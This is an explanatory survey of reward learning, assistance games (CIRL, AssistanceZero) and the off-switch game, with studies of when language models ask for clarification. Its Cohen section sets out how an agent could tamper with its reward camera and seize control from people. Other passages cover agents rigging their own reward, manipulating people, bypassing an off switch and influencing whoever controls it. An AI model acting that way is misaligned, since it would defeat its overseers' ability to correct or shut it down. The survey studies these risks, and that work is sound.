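In the filing example, γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1 for each minute that begins with the papers in the drawer. Let Φ be 5 for the drawer and 0 for the desk. The new function gives 4.5 for getting the papers into the drawer and 0.5 for each minute they stay there. A successful attempt at filing is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, the same as under the original function. A noisily rational owner would behave identically under both functions, so the robot could never tell which one the owner had, but it wouldn't need to, because both lead to the same best policy.

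People can also give feedback by comparing two stretches of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues prove the surprising result that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. Let G₁ and G₂ be the total rewards of the two stretches. A standard model of human error is:

P(person prefers 2) = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

With β = 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time if it is better by 1 point, and 88% of the time if it is better by 2. How often they make mistakes therefore shows how much better the option is. Someone who never made mistakes would pick the better option every time in both cases, so their choices would show only which option is better.

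Knowing the order of a person's preferences is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. A robot might know that its owner prefers filed papers to papers on the desk, and papers on the desk to shredded papers, but still not know whether to use a filing machine that shreds one page in a hundred. With unlimited noisy comparisons of every possible stretch of behaviour, the robot could learn the reward for every transition that can occur, as long as people's errors followed the formula exactly.

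Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of feedback leave only harmless ambiguity if the agent just needs the best policy for the environment in which the feedback was collected. Perfect comparisons are an exception. A change of environment can turn a harmless ambiguity into a serious one. Suppose filing succeeds 80% of the time, and compare these reward functions:

| | Reward if filing succeeds | Reward if filing fails | Average at 80% success | Average at 100% success |
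|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes success | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Likes failure | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

At 80%, the owner's filing behaviour would be the same under either function. But if the robot then gets a better gripper and always succeeds, it matters a great deal which function it learned. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward function learned from behaviour alone could have any average value. This particular ambiguity disappears if rewards depend only on the state and action, not on the action's outcome.

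Watching the owner in several environments can help, because an owner who liked failure would use a better gripper differently from one who wanted to succeed. Combining two kinds of feedback also helps if each contains information the other lacks. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so varying the environment may help more.

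But varying the environment can't remove the problem of irrationality, because an anti-rational owner with the reversed reward behaves the same in every environment as a rational owner with the original reward. The results of Skalse and colleagues also assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent can't infer that model from behaviour alone.

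### The signal and what it stands for

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a reward signal is also ambiguous, even though the agent receiving it no longer has to interpret anyone's behaviour. If people send a large reward to indicate that the world is in a good state, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

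Michael Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. His example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Cohen says the agent might form a distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or a proximal model, in which the reward is the number the camera reads.

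The number on the box has always matched the number the camera sees, so both models fit the agent's past rewards perfectly. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, which refutes the distal model's prediction that it would match the box. From then on, the agent can get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and preventing anyone from interfering.

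Cohen's argument that this would end in disaster rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out treating the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the models costs it little.
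5. Its possible actions include some that would let it take control from people.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people, at any contest that it is possible to win.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the agent's probabilities and how far ahead it plans. Suppose honest work brings a reward of 0.6 a day, running the test means giving up one day's reward, and controlling the camera would bring 1 a day if the proximal model is correct. An agent that gives the proximal model a probability of 1% expects to gain 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 from the test for each later day, so the test is worthwhile if the agent plans for more than 150 days after it. At a probability of one in a billion, the agent would have to plan about four million years ahead. The household robot used the same value-of-information calculation when it decided to ask about the magazines.

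Current-reward-function optimisation, which Everitt and colleagues analysed, does not prevent this if the function scores the camera's output. An agent that infers its goal from human actions faces a similar ambiguity, because it learns of those actions through a record. It might conclude that people acted as they did to have human-like actions entered into the machine. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss this hypothesis from the start. Uncertainty about the reward therefore solves the problem only if the agent's prior strongly favours hypotheses about the world over hypotheses about the record.

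### Objections to Cohen's argument

Cohen accepts that the third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler model than one in which the program is on Earth, inside a computer that evaluates simulated games. But an agent doing complicated work in the real world may already need a detailed understanding of computers and cameras, so the proximal model would add little complexity.

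An interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards didn't count. Cohen replied that if people pressed a button to mark these cases, the agent could revise the proximal model to "the number the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". He thought that enough such cases might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would ignore it. He wanted researchers to find out whether this could work.

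Designers could also make the other assumptions false. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards has little reason to spend time on tests, although one that cares only about the next hour might try to break the clock. Cohen's pessimistic agent with a mentor doesn't satisfy the second assumption. To make the fifth assumption false, he has also proposed sealing an agent in a room with its human operator and having it care only about rewards it receives before the operator leaves.

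Alex Turner raises a deeper objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward is part of the process that selects an agent, and that the selected agent needn't care about reward at all. Similarly, a breeder can keep choosing the dogs that perform best at a task without the dogs ever learning that they are being selected.

Cohen replied that some tasks require an agent to learn its goal as it goes along. For example, an agent moved between unfamiliar video games has to use some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it could interfere with that observation. He also doubted that an agent could be far better than people at maximising reward without trying to.

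These replies don't rule out an agent that uses the score to learn the rules but doesn't value points it gets by cheating. A chess player can learn from the scoreboard without wanting to alter it. In Cohen's terms, such an agent has a strong initial bias towards the distal model. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether training will produce that bias, which the formal argument can't settle.

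Both sides also appeal to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but did not make this their main goal. Cohen thinks better training methods will produce agents whose goals are closer to what the training selects for. Evolution could not prepare people for sperm banks before they existed, whereas a training program can test a policy in simulated situations that have never occurred.

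### When the agent can steer the answer

Putting paper over a camera does not change what people want, but in some learning processes the agent's actions determine which reward function it ends up with. Armstrong and colleagues define such a process by P(R | h), the probability it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. An uninfluenceable process, which works by learning facts about the environment μ, satisfies:

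P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summing over environments μ

A process is unriggable if the reward function the agent ends up with is, on average, the same whatever policy it follows. This is a weaker condition, because an action could change the result in particular cases as long as the changes cancel out on average.

In the main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function assigns 10 to becoming a banker, while the doctor reward function assigns only 1 to becoming a doctor.

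| What the child believes | Kind of process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. If their answers are independent, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so choosing whom to ask doesn't make either answer more likely. But suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would make the banker reward certain, and asking the father would make the doctor reward certain. No fact about the environment could make both conclusions true, so the process is influenceable. If the child knows the answers in advance, it can choose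 its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

An agent with a riggable process can make choices that are worse under every reward function. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point under both careers' reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such a sacrifice if we relabel its reward functions suitably. With an unriggable process, the best policy never makes such a sacrifice.

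An unriggable process can still lead an agent to behave badly. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. Because losing on purpose is much easier than winning, the agent makes the swap and then loses.

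Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small grid world, where the agent could collect money as a banker or a stethoscope as a doctor. Each step cost 0.1, and the father was closer than the mother. Until the agent asked a parent, it gave each reward function even odds. They compared it with an agent whose correct reward was whatever the mother would say if asked:

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent did | Its own estimate | Its reward by the mother's answer | The other agent's reward |
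|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asked the father and followed his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

Even when the ordinary agent knew the mother would say "banker", it had to walk over and ask her before it could count this as its reward. When it knew both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking, as Armstrong's earlier agent had avoided hearing the word "cake".

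The other agent illustrates a general remedy, which is to define the reward by what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed policy. For example, an agent could maximise the reward we would have written on a note and put in an envelope an hour from now if we had not switched the agent on. The agent could still put its own note in the envelope, but that note would give it no information about what we would have written.

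This remedy requires designers to decide a lot in advance, including exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. An uninfluenceable process can also be wrong. An agent could learn the mother's opinion perfectly when the child's own wishes mattered instead.

Here the agent again has to separate people's goals from their mistakes. An advertising system might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the products, and conclude that people liked the products. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the purchases could mean either that people now want the products or that the advertisements overrode their judgement.

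Even a small probability that the purchases reflect real wants can lead an agent that maximises expected reward to manipulate people. Suppose leaving people alone yields a reward of 10. Manipulating them yields 2,000 if their new behaviour reflects what they truly want, and 5 if it does not. If the probability that it does is 1%, the expected reward from manipulation is 0.01 × 2,000 + 0.99 × 5 ≈ 25. The agent can choose which wants to create, so it has a reason to look for ones that are easy to satisfy.

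### Do people have a settled reward?

These methods mostly assume that a true reward exists and that the difficulty is finding it. But people may not have complete preferences about situations they have never considered. Some of the evidence Armstrong and Mindermann collect about human judgement supports this objection. People's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. In one study, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

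Suppose the household robot asks what to do with the box of magazines, and the owner says "recycle them" if the robot has just mentioned the clutter in the hall but "keep them" if it has just mentioned the owner's childhood. There may be no earlier fact that makes Clear or Keep the true reward. The way the robot asks helps to create the preference, so its learning process is influenceable even if it is trying to be honest. Collecting more answers would not necessarily make its probabilities converge.

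The assumption of a settled reward can also make a robot stop asking too soon. An owner might say that a tidy house is all that matters and confirm it when asked. If the owner had a complete reward function and could report it accurately, the robot could take this answer literally and throw out the family photographs. But the owner was probably thinking of an ordinary evening with papers on the desk. A robot that understood this would ask about cases where tidiness conflicts with other things the owner cares about.

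The objection matters less in familiar situations, where people's preferences are usually stable enough to guide a robot. Even incomplete preferences can rule out many actions. The owner may have no settled view about the magazines, but would object to the robot burning down the house, however it phrased the question.

For unfamiliar cases, designers could define the true reward as the result of some process, such as what the owner would conclude after a week of careful thought without the robot's influence. The robot would then have a fact to learn that its own actions couldn't change. But designers would still have to choose the process, and different processes could give different answers. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that philosophers have suggested several, all of which remain underdefined and disputed. One is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles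 and particular judgements until the two are consistent.

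## Can an assistant be built that stays unsure of its user's goal?

Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design both treat people as a source of data. In an assistance game, the person is a second player who wants the machine to succeed and can act to help it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the game its usual definition.

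"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" starts from two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that watches its owner every morning and adopts the owner's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed aim of getting the owner what the owner wants. The second fault, which is harder to fix, is that the method assumes the person acts as efficiently as if the robot weren't there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare supplies are.

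### The definition

An assistance game is a list ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The states S and discount factor γ are the same as in a Markov decision process. A^H and A^R are the actions available to the human and the robot, and the transition probabilities T depend on what both of them do. Θ is a set of reward parameters, each of which picks out one candidate for the true reward. The game runs as follows:

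1. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter θ from the distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ.
2. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions.
3. Both score R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), although the robot doesn't see the amount. Each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, and they choose again.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, even though nothing in this list requires either.

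The robot's side of the game is simplest if we fix the person's policy, π_H(a^H | s, θ), which gives the probability of each human action for each state and goal. The person then becomes part of the robot's environment. In 2020 Shah and colleagues showed that the robot is left with a single-agent problem called a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is θ. The robot keeps a probability b(θ) for each goal and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the person acts:

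b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a^H | s, θ)

The best it can do from state s with beliefs b is

V(s, b) = max over a^R of E[ R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) + γV(s′, b′) ]

The value of the next step depends on the new beliefs b′, so an action that draws an informative response from the person can be the best one even if it achieves nothing else.

### Asking, waiting and being corrected

Suppose the household robot and its owner need to shelve some books. The owner has one arrangement in mind, either by subject or by author, and the robot thinks the two are equally likely. The robot has five turns and can shelve one book per turn. A book in the right place is worth 1, and a misplaced book is worth −2, which includes the owner's effort in moving it. The owner moves any misplaced book at once and answers questions truthfully.

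If the robot guesses one order and sticks to it regardless, each book is worth −0.5 on average, and the five together are worth −2.5. It has three better ways to start:

- Asking uses up a turn and costs the owner some patience, c. The robot then shelves four books correctly, for a total of 4 − c.
- Waiting also uses up a turn. If the owner is shelving books too, the next one shows the robot which order to use, for a total of 4. Otherwise the robot learns nothing and has to ask or guess with four turns left.
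- The robot can shelve one book on a guess and see whether the owner moves it. If the guess is right, the total is 1 + 4 = 5, and if it is wrong, −2 + 4 = 2. The average is 3.5.

| What the owner is doing | Cost of a question | Ask first | Wait first | Shelve one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelving books too | 0.2 | 3.8 | **4.0** | 3.5 |
| Reading nearby | 0.2 | **3.8** | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| On the phone, but watching | 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | **3.5** |

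With the same aim, the robot waits in the first case, asks in the second, and tries a book in the third. If the owner leaves the book alone, that is evidence too, because the owner would have moved it if it were in the wrong place.

A robot certain that the owner wanted the books arranged by subject would do none of this. It would expect to score 5 by starting immediately. If the owner moved a book, the robot would still shelve the next one the same way, because Bayes' rule cannot change a probability of 1.

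The uncertain robot's good behaviour depends on having the right model of how its owner acts, π_H. If the owner were too busy to move misplaced books, the robot would take each book left in place as confirmation that it belonged there, and would confidently fill the shelf in the wrong order.

### When the person teaches

So far the owner's policy has been fixed, but an owner who knows how the robot learns can do better by changing that policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which an owner and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The owner first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot will learn nothing more, so it acts on the average value of θ given what it saw the owner make.

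Suppose θ is 0.49, so two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1. A person acting as if alone would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ was below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two kinds are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

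In the best joint policy, the person makes one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, the two choices are equal in total value, because 92 staples at 51/92 each are worth 51, the same as one pair plus fifty more.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then had to act alone. In an efficient demonstration, the person steered straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. In an instructive one, the person also visited the second-best area. Across 500 random reward functions, instructive demonstrations gave the robot a better estimate of the reward and improved its performance. The robot learned most when it modelled the person as fairly competent but not perfect. It learned nothing if it assumed the person acted at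 random, and if it assumed perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies also reduces to a single-agent problem with a hidden state, in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players. This problem is hard to solve because the coordinator has to decide what the person would do under every possible θ. With 3 actions and 20 candidate goals, that means choosing among 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person knows the goal. Their method also works with people who are not perfectly rational.

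The coordinator is a mathematical convenience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that programming both players to follow an agreed policy is "clearly infeasible in reality", so a real assistant has to work with whatever people do.

### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting a particular gemstone. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried a much larger one in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. A person and an assistant build a house, but only the person has the blueprint. Both can move around, place blocks and break them in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, with ten block types including air. This version has more than 10^400 possible goals and over 20,000 possible actions. A correct placement or removal is worth 1 and an incorrect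 one −1, whichever player makes it.

Volunteers had built the houses in an earlier study. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants on some of the houses and tested them on others, using a computer model of a human player in place of a real person.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy directly towards whatever has earned more reward. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint, but it was almost useless without it. They think the reward was too noisy to learn from. It depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the house often lost a point. The clearest pattern early in training was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do next to nothing.

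Laidlaw and colleagues got slightly better results from PPO when they rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and gave it extra training on placing the right type. But this setup is no longer an assistance game, and they warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero instead separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It builds on AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero needs to know what each move leads to and how good the result is. An assistant knows neither, because the first depends on what the person does next and the second on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore uses one neural network with four outputs:

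- a probability for each action the assistant might take
- an estimate of how much reward is still to come
- a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house
- a probability for each action the person might take next

The search uses the last two to imagine what would follow from an action. It estimates the reward by averaging over possible goals, given the history h of play up to that point in the search:

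R̂(h, a^H, a^R) = Σ_θ R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) × P(θ | h)

For example, if the network gives a 60% chance that a location should hold a plank and a 40% chance that it should stay empty, placing a plank there is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the percentages are reversed, placing it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better by waiting for more evidence.

| Assistant | Human model's actions | Share of house finished | Share built by assistant |
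|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 71% | – |
| PPO | 203 | 72% | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 191 | 74% | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 80% | 27% |

The search mattered mainly during training. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off afterwards and used only the network's first output, the assistant did just as well. But a version of the network that could not remember earlier steps contributed nothing to the house, as one would expect if the assistant succeeded by gathering evidence about the goal.

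Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's commercial ones. One learned to predict what a human builder would do next, much as a coding tool completes a line of code. The other was a version of the first, trained further to imitate an expert human assistant. A more realistic human model needed 245 actions when building alone, 240 and 241 with these two assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. They did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers use to tune chatbots to people's ratings, because they thought raters would struggle to judge single actions, most of which were just steps in some direction.

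### The study with real people

Sixteen people each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human who could not see the blueprint. They didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

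Participants were most impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. It could also help when it knew very little, for example by digging out the foundations once the person had marked the outline.

This is good evidence that an assistant can act well while unsure of a complicated goal, but each participant had a complete blueprint, so there was always a settled answer for the assistant to find. The assistant had also trained only on houses, with a fixed rule for scoring them, and was uncertain only about which house the blueprint showed. It never asked a question, because the game has no action for asking one.

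### What it costs

An assistant that infers goals from behaviour needs a good model of behaviour, and the obvious models were bad. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two models of human builders simply to maximise reward. These finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. They also predicted people's actions poorly, and assistants trained with them did worst overall. Models trained to imitate 18 recorded sessions by five people predicted actions well, but small errors built up and they finished only about 70% of a house in twenty minutes, while people finished 95%. The best models searched for good actions while staying close to the imitation. People's behaviour is much easier to record in a small block world than at work or in conversation.

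The assistant also needs a prior over goals. Laidlaw and colleagues took theirs from an existing collection of houses, and drew the test houses from the same collection. Even so, the network tended to memorise the houses it had seen most recently, so they had to penalise it for departing too far from its earlier predictions. The assistant would probably be less helpful to someone who wanted to build something unlike those houses, such as a ship.

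Training also takes a lot of computation. It ran for 500 rounds, in each of which 256 copies of the game ran for 64 steps, with 100 simulated lines of play before every action, or about 800 million simulations in all. It also required writing a simplified version of Minecraft that ran about a hundred times faster than the original. Running the finished assistant took much less computation, since a single graphics card could keep up with the game in real time.

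### Do language models notice an unclear request?

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that developers could train chatbots in the same way. The messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The researchers argue that developers discourage clarifying questions by rating single replies, as they usually do. Scoring the whole conversation would give the assistant a reason to ask them. The judge's verdict would still be a proxy reward, so the assistant could again learn to exploit it.

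*Knowing but Not Showing* (May 2026) found that existing language models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked directly whether it was ambiguous and in what way. But when simply given the question, they rarely asked for clarification. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

Models that act in an environment can also carry on when they are no longer told their task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) stopped agents partway through a task, replaced its description with "xxxx", and let them either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took an ordinary action in 81% of responses in a simulated household, 37% in a science laboratory and 95% in an online shop, both also simulated. The agents could still see what they had done so far, so they may sometimes have reasonably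 inferred the missing task. An assistant in an assistance game would also act if the history made the goal clear enough. But the rates differ so much between settings that cues in the environment seem to affect whether a model asks.

How readily a model asks for clarification also depends on the software around it. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and run it step by step. Over 20,160 runs, it compared fully specified tasks with versions in which the goal, the context or a constraint was missing or ambiguous. How often an agent asked for clarification, and how much its requests could be expected to help, varied more between harnesses than between models. The combinations of model and harness that did best on clear tasks did not always do best on unclear ones. Developers therefore cannot measure a model's readiness to ask in one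 harness and assume it will be the same in another.

An agent that is unsure what its user wants can ask, guess silently, or state its assumption and go ahead. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which tests agents that write research reports, has a separate category for replies that take the third option. Stating the assumption lets the user correct it. This works best when a wrong assumption would do little harm.

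### Can training make them ask better questions?

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure doesn't achieve much. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models with such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained models by reinforcement learning with two extra rewards. One, at the end, depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The other scores each question by how much the user's reply helps:

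gain = log P(correct answer | with the reply) − log P(correct answer | without it)

A separate model, fixed during training, supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. The gain from a polite but uninformative question is zero. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise argues that, without such a signal, models default to generic, safe questions.

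An assistant using the *CLEAT* method (October 2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set called IN3. An assistant could reach that rate simply by always asking. Across both vague and clear instructions, the one using CLEAT correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time, the best result of the methods compared. Other methods with similar rates of asking could differ a lot in accuracy.

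Asking more questions doesn't always help, even when the request is vague. *Asking What Matters* (2026) had coding agents question a simulated user before starting work. Extra questions could waste the user's effort without improving the result, because irrelevant or unusable answers cancelled out whatever the agent learned. *LHAW* (2026) measures how much performance improves per question on long tasks, and varies how burdensome the agent believes asking to be. In the bookshelf example, changing that burden was enough to make the robot stop asking and try a book instead.

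These experiments show that training can improve a model's questions, but not that the model has a probability distribution over what its user wants. A model could learn which kinds of request call for a question without representing the alternatives. Laidlaw and colleagues also needed the blueprint of every training house. Li and colleagues similarly needed the correct answer and a label for whether each request was ambiguous, which real requests don't include.

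### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies also publish guidelines on how their models should interpret instructions. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and finds that it has deleted all the files. To avoid this, the Model Spec says the assistant should watch for steps that are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and check with the user first when necessary. An action is sensitive in this sense if it would be good under one candidate goal and bad under another, which is also when more information about the goal is worth gathering.

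OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published in March 2026, puts more emphasis on acting. It says an agent with incomplete instructions should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The company revised the Spec that October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions and values, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want.

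OpenAI thus treats an instruction as one piece of evidence of intent among many. But the Spec is not an assistance game. OpenAI tells the model to weigh the evidence but gives it no prior and no penalty for asking, and sets boundaries that hold whatever the user turns out to want. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the Spec gives too little help with hard cases. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and finds the revised document much like the old one in philosophy and practice. The Spec also describes behavior that OpenAI is still working towards. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

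Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models is a 37-page document meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). THE Journal reported in September 2026 that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Because this is a rule, a model would have to obey it even when sure of what the user wanted. In an assistance game, by contrast, the robot accepts correction because it might be wrong about the goal, and the off-switch game shows how far that reason holds.

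## Does an agent unsure of its reward let people switch it off?

A robot with a fixed goal usually has a reason to keep itself running, even without a survival instinct, because being switched off would stop it from reaching almost any goal. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal could remove this reason. They studied a very small assistance game in which the robot is considering one action and a person can switch it off.

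### The game and its theorem

Let U be the action's true value to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the switch. Both players then score U.
- It can switch itself off, for a score of 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, for a score of U, or switches the robot off, for a score of 0.

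A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. The robot can therefore compare waiting with its other options:

waiting − acting = P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

waiting − switching off = P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0]

The first line is the harm the person prevents by using the switch. The second is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off. Neither can be negative, so the robot never does worse on average by waiting. If the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, both are positive, and waiting is strictly better than either alternative. This result is closely related to Good's theorem on free information, with the person's decision as the observation.

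In Russell's example, a program called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds a case in which Rob is more confident and puts the value anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but its advantage has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, so Rob would stop asking if interrupting Alice lowered the value of asking by more than 0.5.

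If Rob were certain that the hotel was worth 40, asking a perfectly rational Alice would be just as good as booking without asking. If she might refuse by mistake, booking without asking would be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of U has a reason to bypass the switch unless the person is rational.

The person's decision also has to depend on U. Suppose lightning might cut the robot's power while it waits, with the same probability whether the action is good or bad. Waiting then reduces the chances of a good action and a bad one equally, so it can't beat both alternatives. The robot has a reason to preserve the switch because the person using it knows more than the robot does.

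That person need not know more about values than the agent does. Rob might know exactly what Alice wants, a quiet room, but not know that the hotel is next to a building site. If Alice knows about the site, Rob should still ask her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's utility function could need an off switch for this reason.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that is sure of its goal and sure that oversight would never correct its mistakes. Such an agent gains by making people less likely to overrule it, even if its goal is human welfare. It has no reason to harm them, but it could make itself indispensable or influence the few people who control the switch. Clark argues that this incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain of its objective, if its uncertainty is well calibrated and people choose rationally.

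### When people make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to know when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

They model less extreme mistakes with a noisily rational person, who allows an action worth U with probability

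π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

Here a larger β means more mistakes, whereas in the earlier formulas it meant fewer. At β = 5, Alice would refuse a hotel worth 10 to her 12% of the time, and at β = 10 she would refuse it 27% of the time. Applying this to both versions of Rob's decision gives the following values:

| | Hotel worth −40 to 60 | Hotel worth −10 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | 40 |
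| Ask, if Alice makes no mistakes | 18 | 40.5 |
| Ask, if β = 5 | 17.6 | 40.2 |
| Ask, if β = 10 | 16.5 | 39.5 |

When β is 10, the less certain Rob still gains a lot by asking, but the more confident Rob does better by booking without asking, because Alice's mistaken refusals would lose more value than her correct ones would protect.

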